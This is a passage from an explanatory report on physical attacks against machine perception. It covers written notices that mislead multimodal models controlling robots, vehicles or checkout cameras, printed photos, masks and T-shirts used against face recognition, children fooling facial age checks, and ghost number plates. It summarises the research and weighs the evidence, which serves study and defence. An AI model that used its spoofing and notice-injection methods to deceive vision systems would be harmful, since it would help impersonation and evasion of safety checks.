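Ling and colleagues write that multimodal models are still too slow for safety-critical control of cars, and that developers use them mainly to describe scenes and explain decisions. A model in that role could mislead an engineer or a passenger but could not steer the car. The danger may be closer for drones, because, according to Burbano and colleagues, some commercial drone controllers already let owners connect ordinary commercial models. Chang and colleagues list robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 among the systems that plan actions from what they see. Cardenas,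 at UC Santa Cruz, expects such models to play a major role in robots that deal with people.

The argument from slowness may not hold for long. Sun and Zhang's models controlled a robot arm without special training, including in five trials with a real arm. Anyone with a robot arm and a model subscription can now set up a machine that reads its surroundings and acts on them, and a hobbyist's machine will probably have fewer safeguards than a car maker's.

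None of the experiments above tested a commercial driverless taxi, delivery drone or shop system. Shop systems are the least studied of the three. A checkout camera that uses a multimodal model to identify goods could, in principle, mistake one product for another because of a label. The SCAM results suggest that the choice of model would matter more than the attacker's effort.

### What would settle the matter

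Companies could say whether a multimodal model can start, stop or redirect their product, and which other checks apply. They would not need an experiment to answer this, but outsiders cannot easily find it out by watching a vehicle.

Where such a model does have control, the formula from the sorting study needs a third factor, the chance that the machine carries out a wrong decision. If a separate safety check stopped nine wrong decisions in ten, for example, the 27 per cent measured for GPT-4o would fall to 2.7 per cent. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and the studies that measured the first two factors did not try to measure the third on a commercial product. Some studies also leave out the first factor. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), on teams of cooperating robots, fed the text straight to the models without a camera, and for that reason describes its success rates as an upper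 bound.

A convincing test would use an unmodified product in a closed area. People with no training would put up ready-made misleading, harmless and useful notices, and testers would record the machine's actions as well as the model's output. The useful notices are essential because a machine that ignored every sign would otherwise get a perfect score. Testers should also try notices designed for one model on several others. If the notices still worked, many unskilled people could use a single published sign against different models.

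In the sorting study, the three models' explanations almost always mentioned the notes that succeeded. A company that stores its models' explanations could therefore search them for decisions that cite a written notice, then compare each case with the camera footage. This would find some attacks that nobody noticed at the time and show how often innocent signs mislead the same models.

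## Printed photos and masks at face-recognition checks

Face checks now unlock phones, record office attendance, approve payments and open airport gates. An attacker may need only a picture of another person's face to pass as them, without a computed pattern or a carefully worded sign. Consumer groups have unlocked most of the phone models they tested with pictures, and staff at a Chinese neighbourhood office appear to have used the same method to skip work.

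### Whose face it is, and whether it is live

A face check tests whether the face matches the enrolled user and whether it belongs to a live person. To test the match, software turns the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list stored when the user enrolled. A good photograph passes this comparison because it shows the right person, so only the liveness check can catch it, however accurate the matching is.

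Suppose a photo or mask matches the stored face with probability m and passes the liveness check with probability a. If the two results are independent, it gets past the system with probability a × m. For a clear picture, m is close to 1, so this probability is close to a. If the system has no liveness check, a = 1.

Depth sensing makes a printed photo less likely to pass a face check because it measures the shape of whatever is in front of the camera, and a sheet of paper is not shaped like a face. Apple's security guide explains that Face ID, the face check on iPhones, projects thousands of infrared dots and reads them to build a depth map, and also takes an infrared picture. A mask may have the shape of a face, and Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* says that Face ID uses neural networks designed to spot masks.

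Presentation attack detection is the broader term for techniques that tell live people from stand-ins. Passive techniques look for signs of paper, a screen or a mask in the picture. Active techniques ask the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. According to Zhoushan Evening News' *人脸认证时千万记得穿衣服冲上热搜* (2026), Zhang Junping, a Chinese professor who explains AI in online videos, said the checks began to ask for movement because some families had kept collecting dead relatives' pensions by submitting photographs of them.

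A liveness prompt stops a still photo. However, Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* describes how a security adviser passed a liveness check with a digital attack that fed video straight into the system.

### What the test standard measures

Laboratories test these detectors according to an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. ISO's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines three error rates that matter most here:

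- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one kind of stand-in that the detector takes for a live person.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that the detector takes for an attack.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attempts that the whole system accepts. It corresponds to a × m above.

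Testers calculate the APCER separately for each kind of stand-in, and ISO explains why with an example of two systems tested on ten kinds. System 1 catches every attack of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for an average of 90 per cent. System 2 catches 85 per cent of each kind. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind gets past System 1 every time, so System 2 is the safer choice despite its lower average.

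ISO also warns that an error rate above zero proves only that a stand-in can work. A more experienced tester might get a higher rate, and another laboratory may not reproduce the result. No one can test every possible stand-in, so a perfect score covers only the kinds tested.

Commercial products differ widely on these measures. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned a test of 18 liveness products, and the results came out in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* described liveness detection as far worse than face matching. One of the products let no attacks through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

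An earlier round of testing showed how hard it is to stop every attack without turning away real users. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that two of 15 passive products stopped every attack. One of them kept wrongful rejections within the test's 3 per cent limit on two of the three phones, and the other exceeded the limit on all three.

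### Clocking in for absent colleagues

In October 2025 a resident of Wenzhou, in eastern China, complained that staff of a neighbourhood committee were clocking in for absent colleagues. According to The Star's *China public servants use face masks to bypass facial recognition* (2025), a reprint of a *South China Morning Post* report, the staff made paper masks from printed pictures of their colleagues' faces so that one person could check in for several. A surveillance camera above the attendance machine recorded them doing this.

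MustShareNews' *Community officials in China allegedly use printed masks to falsify attendance records* adds that the accused included the community's Party secretary. When asked on 28 November whether the allegation was true, he replied, "How would I know if someone else accused me?" The local authority had accepted the complaint and promised an answer by 31 December. When The Star's article appeared on 11 December, it was unclear how many people had taken part or how the resident obtained the footage.

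The footage is better evidence about the machine than about any individual, but it does not show why the machine accepted the masks. A social media user guessed that low resolution was the cause. The weakness was not new, as The Star mentions a 2022 report in the newspaper *Legal Daily* that printed faces had worked on some machines.

This is a clear case of low-skill impersonation outside a laboratory, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The participants used the same machine every working day and could practise on it. Their colleagues, if willing, could easily give them photos. The attendance log would have looked normal, and the practice was exposed only by an outside complaint.

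Liveness detection would probably have stopped the masks, but it cannot stop every fraud by insiders. In September 2025, Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission announced that all eight people charged over a construction site's attendance records had pleaded guilty (ICAC, 2025). They had altered the face images registered in the system and defrauded a contractor of more than $250,000 in wages. A live person whose face matched a false record could then pass both the liveness test and the face match.

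### Phones that open for a photograph

The largest set of tests is on phones. Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that the British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and unlocked 133 of them (64 per cent) with a printed photo of the owner. The share unlocked this way was 53 per cent in 2023, 72 per cent in 2024 and 63 per cent in 2025.

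The Dutch Consumers' Association found a similar weakness, according to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026). Older results from both organisations appear in Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* and Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo*.

| Tester and period | Phones tested | Unlocked by a photo | Share |
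|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Consumers' Association, 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which?, first results, from August 2022 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Which?, from October 2022 to early 2026 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Dutch Consumers' Association, from June 2023 to July 2026, phones still on sale | 133 | 92 | 69% |

These figures are based on the number of phone models tested, so a model that sells ten million units counts the same as one that hardly sells. This means 64 per cent is not the chance that a randomly chosen phone will open for a photo. The testers also choose which models to buy, so the figure could get worse in a year when they buy more budget phones, even if no phone got worse. Still, two organisations with separate samples both found that most models fail, and neither found the steady improvement one might expect since 2019.

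Speight notes that most British banking apps and Google Wallet detect the weaker face-recognition systems and require a fingerprint or PIN instead, which limits the harm. But someone who gets past the lock screen could still read private messages and send email from the owner's account.

A thief needs a photo of the owner as well as the phone, and a pickpocket often doesn't know who the owner is. A partner, relative or colleague usually has both the phone and a photo, so the most likely misuse may be snooping by someone the owner knows, rather than misuse by the thieves Which? focuses on. Such snooping would seldom reach the police or a newspaper.

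### Why makers ship the weaker kind

Google's rules for Android phones let face and fingerprint checks accept some spoofs, meaning copies of the owner's face or fingerprint. Android's *Biometrics* describes three classes of check. All three may unlock the screen, but only the two strongest may work with apps. According to Android's testing guidance, as published in 2024, the strongest class may accept up to 7 per cent of spoofs, and the other two up to 20 and 30 per cent. Every class must keep the chance of accepting a random stranger to one in 50,000, so even the strongest may accept spoofs at 3,500 times the rate allowed for strangers.

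The effect of a limit depends on the number of tries. If tries were independent, a copy that worked 7 per cent of the time would have about a 30 per cent chance (1 − 0.93⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries. A copy that worked 30 per cent of the time would have an 83 per cent chance. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reported that when Google published the limits, some biometrics specialists objected that even the strongest class should accept only about 1 per cent. That would cut the chance over five tries to about 5 per cent. Repeated tries with the same picture are not really independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

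A phone could therefore meet the limits of the lowest class and still unlock when shown a photo in a consumer test. Google lets manufacturers choose the class.

Cost is part of the explanation. Speight writes that budget and mid-range Android phones mostly rely on an ordinary camera, while Honor, for example, offers depth sensing on its Pro models. But a high price does not guarantee a secure check, since the Dutch testers also unlocked Samsung's S25 Ultra, which cost €1,250.

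Convenience probably matters too. An owner who unlocks a phone 50 times a day would face one or two wrongful rejections a day at a rate of 3 per cent, and about five at 10 per cent, yet may never meet anyone who tries to unlock it with a photo. The sceptics' calculation about robust models involves the same trade-off between a small loss on every use and protection against a rare attack.

The manufacturers' replies to Which? mostly appeal to convenience:

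- Motorola said it built face unlock mainly for convenience and recommended a PIN, password or pattern. It added that its phones demand a manual code after a restart or more than four idle hours.
- Honor also called the feature a convenience, and suggested its Pro models to customers who want more security.
- Fairphone pointed out that Android keeps its face check away from financial apps. It is reviewing the wording of its warnings.
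- OnePlus pointed to a notice that users must read before they can turn the feature on.

Oppo and the phone maker Nothing gave no comment for publication.

These replies are fair about payments but weaker about everything else on the phone. Which? judged that 27 models from Motorola and OnePlus lacked an adequate warning, meaning a prominent notice during set-up that a photo or a lookalike could open the phone. Motorola's advice on patterns is also odd. Which? ranks them below even the weak face checks because bystanders can watch somebody draw one. Xiaomi did better, with clear warnings on 26 vulnerable models. Sandra Molenaar, director of the Dutch association, thinks a warning is not enough and that phones should have either good face recognition or none.

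### Payment terminals and a boarding gate in 2019

Tests at public terminals are older and less thorough. *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* (Roberts, 2019) reports tests that staff of the AI company Kneron ran in several countries. In Asian shops, they used high-quality three-dimensional masks to pay through Alipay and WeChat. At Schiphol, the largest airport in the Netherlands, they got past a self-boarding terminal with just a photo. The team also said that photos had let it into railway stations in China. It could not fool some systems, including Apple's iPhone X.

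Kneron was developing its own face recognition, so it stood to gain from showing that other companies' systems were weak. Roberts gives no number of attempts, and Schiphol, WeChat and Alipay did not answer his questions. The operators may well have changed their equipment in the seven years since.

Kneron thought that fraud with such masks was unlikely to become widespread because specialists had made them, though it saw a risk for wealthy or famous people. Using a photo takes little skill, so the result at the gate is more worrying, even though it comes from a single company's account.

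### Faces printed on T-shirts

Researchers at Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences in Germany have studied a newer substitute for a real face, a T-shirt with a face printed on it. The shirt is meant to impersonate someone, unlike clothing designed to hide the wearer from cameras. For *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) made 100 shirts, each with a different computer-generated face, and took 1,608 pictures of eight people wearing them.

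Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, report that three face detectors found the printed face in more than 99 per cent of the pictures on average. This figure measures how often the software noticed the face, not whether any system let the wearer in. In most of the pictures the detectors also found the wearer's own face, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that a system which sees two faces might take another picture or call for a human.

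The team tested matching separately by cropping the pictures to the printed face and giving them to one open-source program and one commercial product, neither with a liveness check. At a setting that accepts one stranger in a thousand, the open-source program matched 92.7 per cent of printed faces to a different picture of the same invented person, and the commercial product matched 96.7 per cent. So m, in the notation above, was close to 1 once the system had picked the printed face.

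Existing liveness detectors performed poorly on shirts that were not in their training data. When Ibsen and colleagues set two of them to miss only 5 per cent of the attacks, they rejected between 63 and 72 per cent of genuine people. The team's best method, which combined colour and depth, still rejected 18.5 per cent. At a border gate, that would send nearly one traveller in five to an officer. One of the existing detectors did slightly worse with depth data than without it, so adding depth does not guarantee an improvement.

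The 2026 detector is simpler. It checks whether the face is where it should be given the position of the person's body, which requires the whole picture rather than only the cropped face that most detectors examine. It perfectly separated the shirt pictures from 152 pictures of people without such shirts.

This is a promising result on a fairly easy test. All the pictures came from one bright room with a white wall, each showed a single person, and the researchers chose the best threshold using the same pictures they tested the method on. The 152 genuine pictures show only 19 people, so they are not 152 independent trials. If each person counts as one trial, a run without errors puts the true rate of wrongful rejections below about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Counting each picture as a trial would lower that limit to about 2 per cent. The method is specific to shirts and would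 not have caught the masks in Wenzhou. Ibsen and colleagues suggest combining it with conventional detectors. They did not test the method or the shirts at a working border gate.

### What the systems that held had in common

Depth sensing is the most obvious difference between systems that are easier and harder to trick. Speight reports that Apple's Face ID and the depth-sensing systems on phones such as Honor's Pro models are much harder to trick than an ordinary camera. Kneron's failure to trick the iPhone X is consistent with this.

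Phones can also stop a photo without a depth sensor. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 have none for face unlock, yet Speight reports that they meet the requirements of Android's strongest class through machine learning. The Dutch testers found that only Apple and Google made phones that were safe on every model. Samsung's Galaxy S26 series passed the Which? test after the S25 series had failed. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, on a 2023 test of 82 passive detection programs, reported that the best caught most spoofs and that combining several worked better still. A product's performance against photos and masks is therefore a more useful guide than its type of sensor, and missing hardware does not fully explain the problem in cheaper phones.

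An attendant is a different kind of protection, because people notice a paper face at once. The phones, the attendance machine and the boarding terminal all operated with no attendant or an inattentive one. None of the tests compared the same photo or mask with and without an attendant, so the size of the benefit is unknown. ISO treats the degree of supervision as part of how it defines a type of attack, so a laboratory result for an unattended machine should not be applied to a staffed desk.

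An attendant also has to be honest, because one who takes part in the cheating is worse than none. In Wenzhou, the resident accused the head of the committee of leading the scheme. The surveillance camera was more useful there, although nobody seems to have acted on its pictures until the complaint. An employer could check a few random clock-ins against such footage each week, which would cost far less than posting a guard.

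Operators install face checks partly to save on staff. Roberts notes that security agencies were exploring the technology to save money. The savings come from removing the person most likely to notice someone using a printed photo.

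## Age checks and image moderation online

Nobody supervises an online age check, and the person taking it chooses the camera, the lighting and the moment. These checks have become common in Britain since July 2025, when the Online Safety Act began requiring services that allow pornography, or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use checks that reliably tell children from adults. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, reported more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). These services most often offered facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from a picture of their face.

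### How software guesses an age

Facial age estimation uses a model trained on many pictures of people of known age to estimate a person's age in years. Unlike a phone's face unlock, it does not compare the face with a stored one, so it can estimate a stranger's age without identifying them. Several pornography sites told Ofcom that the company running their checks tells them only whether the user passed.

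The estimated age is a guess because people of the same age can look years apart. Some models assign a probability to each age group, and the software takes a weighted average. If a model rates a face equally likely to be about 12 or about 18, the result is 15, even though nothing in the picture suggested 15 in particular. The number is better read as the middle of a range.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, tested seven research models on unaltered pictures, half of which showed children under 13. The age estimates were off by an average of 3.2 to 9.0 years, depending on the model.

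Errors of that size matter a great deal near an age limit. If they follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an average error of 3.2 years means a standard deviation of about 4 years. The chance that someone of age a gets past a threshold T is then 1 − Φ((T − a) / 4), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

| True age | Passes a threshold of 18 | Passes a threshold of 21 | Passes a threshold of 25 |
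|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 40% | 16% | 2% |
| 20 | 69% | 40% | 11% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

With the threshold at the legal age of 18, two in five 17-year-olds would pass without trying to mislead anyone. Ofcom therefore wants services to use a challenge age, a threshold above the legal limit, much as British shops ask for proof of age from customers who look under 25. Users whose estimate falls below the challenge age can still get in if they prove their age another way, for example with photo ID. In this example, a threshold of 25 would inconvenience many young adults, sending 89 per cent of 20-year-olds to a second check. Commercial products may be more accurate than the research models, so the table illustrates the trade-off rather than predicting any real site's error rate.

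Just under two-thirds of the services that used facial age estimation had set a challenge age, most often 21. Those without one included four of the five social media services that put adult content behind an age check. Services may go without a challenge age because they worry about losing users. Pornography sites that introduced checks saw their traffic fall sharply, and each extra step gives people another chance to leave. Price seems an unlikely reason, since a typical check cost about six pence.

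### What the Internet Matters survey counted

The best-known evidence that children get round age checks comes from *The Online Safety Act*, a report that the British online safety organisation Internet Matters published in May 2026. Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents in September 2025. Of the children, 46 per cent thought age checks were easy to get past, 17 per cent thought they were difficult, and 32 per cent said they had got past one in the previous two months.

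Most of the methods they reported did not involve misleading a camera. One was a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

| What the child did | Share of all children surveyed | Misleads a camera? |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a false birth date | 13% | No |
| Used someone else's login | 9% | No |
| Used someone else's device | 8% | No |
| Used a VPN | 7% | No |
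| Used someone else's ID | 6% | No |
| Gave a face check a random photo | 3% | Possibly |

The shares add up to more than 32 per cent, so some children used several methods. A false birth date works only where a site takes the user's word for it. In its *Response to Internet Matters report*, the Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, argues that this shows an absence of age assurance, not a failure of it. The association has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right on this point. A borrowed ID is a genuine document, so no one has altered what the camera sees.

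Only the photo at a face check resembles a physical manipulation, and some of those children may have uploaded a picture file without holding anything up to a camera. But the 3 per cent figure understates how vulnerable face checks are, because most of the children had not met one. Sites had recently asked 53 per cent of the children to verify their age, and 37 per cent of those used a face check, or about 20 per cent of the whole sample. If all the children who used a photo were in that group, they made up roughly 15 per cent of it. This estimate depends on only about 38 children, who may have exaggerated, while others may not have admitted using a photo.

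### The drawn-on moustache

The story that got the most attention came from focus groups that Internet Matters held in February 2026 with 23 children and 21 parents. A mother said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face, and that the check had then put his age at 15. In the Euronews article *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks*, Farrant combined her account with the survey result and wrote that a third of children had bypassed checks, some of them by drawing moustaches.

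The survey's published answers do not include drawn-on facial hair. Internet Matters says focus group participants reported it working in multiple cases, but gives no number. The Age Verification Providers Association says Internet Matters confirmed that these reports came only from the focus groups.

It is also unclear whether the moustache made any difference. Another 12-year-old boy, who mentioned no disguise, told the researchers that a gaming platform had also estimated his age as 15. Under the bell-curve assumption above, more than one in five 12-year-olds would get an estimate of 15 or over. An estimate of 15 would still fail a check for adults, so the story is weak evidence about the sites the law mainly targets.

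Sarridis and colleagues tested the idea more systematically by digitally adding four simple changes, one of them a moustache, to pictures of children. They counted how often a model that had correctly placed a child under 13 then put the same child at 13 or over. The moustache had this effect in 2.5 per cent of cases on average. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, because nearly as many wrong answers became right. The most effective change altered 20.8 per cent of correct decisions on average and 61 per cent for the most vulnerable model. No change altered more than 7.3 per cent for the least vulnerable model.

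The changes were drawings on image files, not make-up in front of a camera, and the team did not test commercial products. The rates also apply only to an age limit of 13. To pass a check for adults, a child's estimated age would have to rise much further. Still, such simple changes take no skill, and some models were very sensitive to them.

A liveness check should pass a boy with a moustache drawn on his face, because he is a live person. The Age Verification Providers Association disagrees, arguing that credible liveness detection should not let a drawn moustache through. Liveness checks should stop a clip of a video game character, a trick that an 11-year-old girl in the focus groups had seen online. Catching the drawn moustache requires a better age model or a higher threshold. Sarridis and colleagues found that retraining only a small final stage of a model, with a few altered pictures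 among the examples, could make it less vulnerable.

A higher threshold protects only against children who pass as older. Some platforms use age estimates to decide which users may chat with each other, and there, mistaking an adult for a child is at least as dangerous as mistaking a child for someone older. Some participants in the focus groups had heard of adults using pictures of children to enter such spaces. The 12-year-old who was estimated to be 15 without a disguise said the estimate had placed him among older users. Moving the threshold cannot solve this problem, because errors in both directions do harm.

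### What Ofcom found

Ofcom's report mostly covers the first six months of the new duties and does not give a final verdict on whether the checks work. The evidence on pornography sites is fairly encouraging. Ofcom tracked the devices of 8- to 14-year-olds and found that 8 per cent visited one in a month. It also found that 87 per cent of the visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children reached an age check and left.

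However, nearly half of the pornography sites they visited had no age check. A child who can go to another site has little reason to fool a camera. This fits the sceptics' argument about road signs, that people will choose the crude method if it works.

Dating apps are a more direct test, because the ones Ofcom examined relied mainly on face checks and were meant to keep children out entirely. In December 2025, 12 per cent of 15 to 17-year-olds who use the internet visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the duties began. Visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, depending on the app, so some of these teenagers probably got in. The December sample had only 118 teenagers, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate rise or fall.

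The services later identified fewer than 0.04 per cent of the users they had checked as under 18. Ofcom notes that this could mean either that few children got in or that the services rarely caught them. The time children spent on the apps makes the second explanation more likely. Several services had no challenge age and two had no liveness detection, so teenagers may not have needed any trick. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of 17-year-olds pass a threshold of 18 with their own faces. The services have since begun to add both safeguards.

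Ofcom's figures for deliberate circumvention are much lower than those from Internet Matters. Among 13 to 17-year-olds, 16 per cent said they knew how to get round age checks and 5 per cent said they had done so in the past year. Ofcom's examples of a check were giving credit card details, sharing photo ID and scanning one's face, whereas Internet Matters also counted false birth dates. Ofcom warns that children may not have wanted to admit getting round checks, and says it has no reliable evidence of how widespread this is.

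In the other survey, 7 per cent of all the children had used a VPN to bypass a check, which is more than a fifth of those who had bypassed one. Ofcom wrongly reports the 7 per cent as a share of the children who had bypassed a check.

Help from adults is harder to prevent than any disguise. Internet Matters found that 17 per cent of parents had helped their child past an age check, and another 9 per cent had allowed it. If a parent takes the face check, the software correctly detects a live adult. A repeat check might reveal that a child is using the account, but most of the services Ofcom questioned do not routinely repeat checks.

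Services could measure the problem by asking a random sample of users who passed a face check to prove their age in another way. Users who had cheated would be the least likely to respond, so a service should report a range. If, out of 1,000 users, 900 were adults, 20 were children and 80 did not respond, children would make up between 2 and 10 per cent of the sample. The second check would collect more personal data, which is a reason to keep the sample small.

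### A limit of sixteen

The British government plans to bar under-16s from some social media services from spring 2027. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) examines how services could tell who is old enough. It accepts facial age estimation, banking checks, digital ID and photo ID, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*. Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026) reports that many adults will also have to prove their age.

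A challenge age is harder to apply at this limit. With the same assumed errors and a threshold of 19, about 16 per cent of 15-year-olds would wrongly pass, while 69 per cent of 17-year-olds, who are old enough, would need a second check. Telecompaper reports that 16 and 17-year-olds without valid photo ID will probably have to take action to get access. According to Ofcom's summary page for its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), credit card checks will not work for them either. Services will therefore be under pressure to set the threshold low, which would let more underage children through. Ofcom also accepts in the summary that no single method removes the risk of circumvention, and it argues for protection in app stores and on devices as well.

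### Objects in front of the camera and image moderation

Platforms also use software to find banned content in users' pictures and live video. In principle, someone could mislead this software with an object or a sign in the scene, because multimodal models tend to rely on written words.

The closest research uses images that somebody edited or composed. EVADE-Bench tests whether models can spot product listings in Chinese online shops that break the rules while avoiding obvious wording. CamHarmTI tests whether models notice harmful text camouflaged within a picture. Scores on both therefore measure how well a model interprets a finished picture, not the chance that an object held up to a camera would get past a platform.

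Very few real cases are publicly known, and there seems to be no well-documented one in which an object or sign placed in front of a camera defeated a platform's moderation. This may be because people who upload a picture can edit the file, which is usually easier than staging a scene.

Live video is harder to edit, and the closest account concerns a livestream. A 12-year-old girl told Internet Matters that her mother had entered her own ID to let her go live, and that she kept her face out of view to avoid a ban. A girl of the same age, possibly the same one, said the platform's software detected that she was under 18 and banned her, but only for ten minutes. If both accounts are accurate, the software could recognise a child's face but could not judge age when no face was visible.

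There may also be few recorded cases because viewers who report a video the software missed seldom know whether the cause was something in the scene, an edit to the file or an ordinary error. Moderators could record the cause when they remove such a video, and platforms could publish the totals without describing the methods used.

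## Number plates and clothing against surveillance cameras

A driver whose number plate is unreadable to cameras benefits on every journey, whereas a child has to get past an age check only once per account. Police, MPs and transport officials in Britain have tried to count these drivers. Their figures are large, but most do not measure how often cameras fail to read a plate.

### How a camera reads a plate

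In ANPR, a camera photographs a passing vehicle, software finds the plate in the picture, and a recognition program turns the characters into text. A computer then checks the text against lists, for example of stolen cars, or uses it to find out whom to charge. The British system collects about 90 million reads a day from more than 18,000 cameras, according to *Ghosts on the road* (2025), a report by the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety, an informal cross-party group.

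BBC News' *Thousands of 'ghost' plates detected in trial* explains that some cameras can read a plate by natural light in good conditions, but all need infrared light in the dark. People cannot see infrared, and two surfaces that look very different in daylight may look alike under it. A plate can therefore be clear to a police officer while the camera records only some or none of its characters.

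The characters are already missing from the image the software receives, so a better recognition program would not recover them. All cameras that depend on the same kind of light share this weakness, whatever software they run.

Number plate cameras also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. In his *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport* (2023), Fraser Sampson, then Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, calculated that even a system with 97 per cent accuracy would produce up to 2.4 million wrong reads a day. A wrong read can send a penalty to an innocent driver, and an offender goes unpunished if the camera misses the plate.

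Cloned plates are a form of impersonation. They copy another vehicle's registration, so the camera reads them correctly and the system charges the wrong person. *UK's flawed number plates system "a threat to national security"*, an article by Regtransfers, a company that sells personalised registrations, cites BBC figures showing that London's councils recorded 22,450 cases in 2021 and 36,794 in 2023. Councils can count cloning because victims dispute the fines. Ghost plates are harder to count because they usually leave nobody with a reason to complain.

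### One vehicle in 15

According to the parliamentary group's December 2025 report, as many as one vehicle in 15 may carry a modified, non-compliant plate, including plates designed to evade ANPR. Other accounts describe the figure differently. Regtransfers quotes a passage of the report in which about one plate in 15 "may be illegible to ANPR cameras". *Crackdown on ghost number plates urged over threat to 'national security'* (Lancefield, 2025) applies the figure to plates designed to evade the cameras, but its picture caption applies it to plates "modified in some way".

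These are very different claims, because a plate can break the rules on typeface or spacing and still be read by cameras every time. Plates with raised characters have added to the confusion. The licensing agency, the DVLA, has said they are legal if they meet the British Standard, but the report calls for a ban and some accounts treat them as ghost plates.

In his letter of October 2023, Sampson had already cited "one recent estimate" that one driver in 15 might be using technology against ANPR, without saying whose estimate it was. The passage that Regtransfers quotes likewise attributes the figure to "recent reports". The inquiry therefore seems to have repeated an estimate that was at least two years old, and it remains unclear how the estimate was made.

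Operators could check the strongest version of the claim by comparing a camera's reads with a count from a sensor in the road. If one passing vehicle in 15 were invisible to the cameras, a system that logged 80 million reads a day would be missing about 5.7 million more (80 million divided by 14), which is more than twice the number of wrong reads in Sampson's example. Dirt, bad weather and broken lamps would cause some of the missed reads, so the comparison would give an upper limit on deliberate evasion.

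The inquiry's sponsors also had interests in the result. According to Regtransfers, the money came from the RAC (a motoring organisation), the Motor Insurers' Bureau and the plate manufacturers' trade association. The report recommends sharply cutting the number of licensed plate sellers from more than 34,000, which would probably suit established manufacturers. These interests don't justify rejecting the report's evidence, but they make an independent count desirable.

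### Rejected offences in London

Another figure in the report comes closer to measuring camera failure. In London, cameras recorded about 13,000 traffic offences a month, 10 to 15 per cent of the total, that the authorities could not pursue because the plate was unreadable. Gilmer and colleagues had expected that when a driver defeated a plate reader, the photograph would simply go to a human reviewer. If that happened in London, the reviewers often could not read the plate either.

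The figure includes plates that were merely dirty or damaged, and it covers only vehicles that committed an offence. Drivers with unreadable plates may well offend more often, since they expect to get away with it. If a share q of vehicles have unreadable plates and each commits k times as many offences as an ordinary vehicle, they account for a share qk / (1 − q + qk) of offences. A share of 12.5 per cent fits one vehicle in 15 offending twice as often as the rest, but also one in 100 offending 14 times as often. The rejected cases are therefore a real loss to the authorities, but the number of drivers responsible cannot be worked out from them.

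### Two weeks at one site in Birmingham

The best-known count of such plates on the road comes from a pilot run by the camera manufacturer Redspeed and West Midlands Police. Its first phase used a new kind of Redspeed camera. Jacques (2025), in *Ground-breaking technology detects thousands of illegal 'ghost plates'*, reports 4,335 detections of 2,961 vehicles in the first two weeks. All were made at a single location in Birmingham, according to IOTA's *MPs warn one-in-15 vehicles have illegal number plates* (2025).

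The figure of more than 4,000 plates that BBC News and IOTA reported is the number of sightings. The number of vehicles is almost a third lower, because some passed more than once.

The published results leave out how many vehicles drove past and how often the camera was wrong. Without the total, the count is weak evidence of how common the plates are. Suppose a share p of the passing vehicles have ghost plates, and the camera flags a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others. It then flags a share d = ps + (1 − p)f of all passing vehicles, so p = (d − f) / (s − f). The table applies this formula to three invented traffic levels, assuming that the camera catches 90 per cent of ghost plates and wrongly flags one ordinary plate in 200.

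| Vehicles passing per day | Share flagged | Estimated share with ghost plates |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| 20,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 40,000 | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The pilot's count fits a rate of one vehicle in 15 only if the site was fairly quiet. On a busy road, the same count would suggest a rate nearer one in 100, and a large share of that could be false alarms. The true rate might be higher, though, if the camera missed many of the plates it was looking for.

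Jacques writes that the vehicles "would likely have gone undetected by traditional systems". To confirm this, the police would have to put an ordinary camera next to the new one and count the flagged vehicles that the ordinary camera failed to read. Without that comparison, the 2,961 vehicles are best described as suspected cases.

### Taxis with a reason to hide

The highest rate of non-compliant plates, 41 per cent, comes from London's licensed taxis and private hire vehicles. The Metropolitan Police and Transport for London found it in 1,000 vehicle checks in March 2023, using cameras that can detect ghost plates. Westminster Brief's *Number Plates Intended to Defeat Enforcement Cameras* (2026) records that a minister gave this figure in the House of Lords in January 2026, when a member asked how large the problem was. The figure is a poor measure of the overall problem, because drivers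 who pay drop-off and road charges every day have far more to gain from such plates than most motorists.

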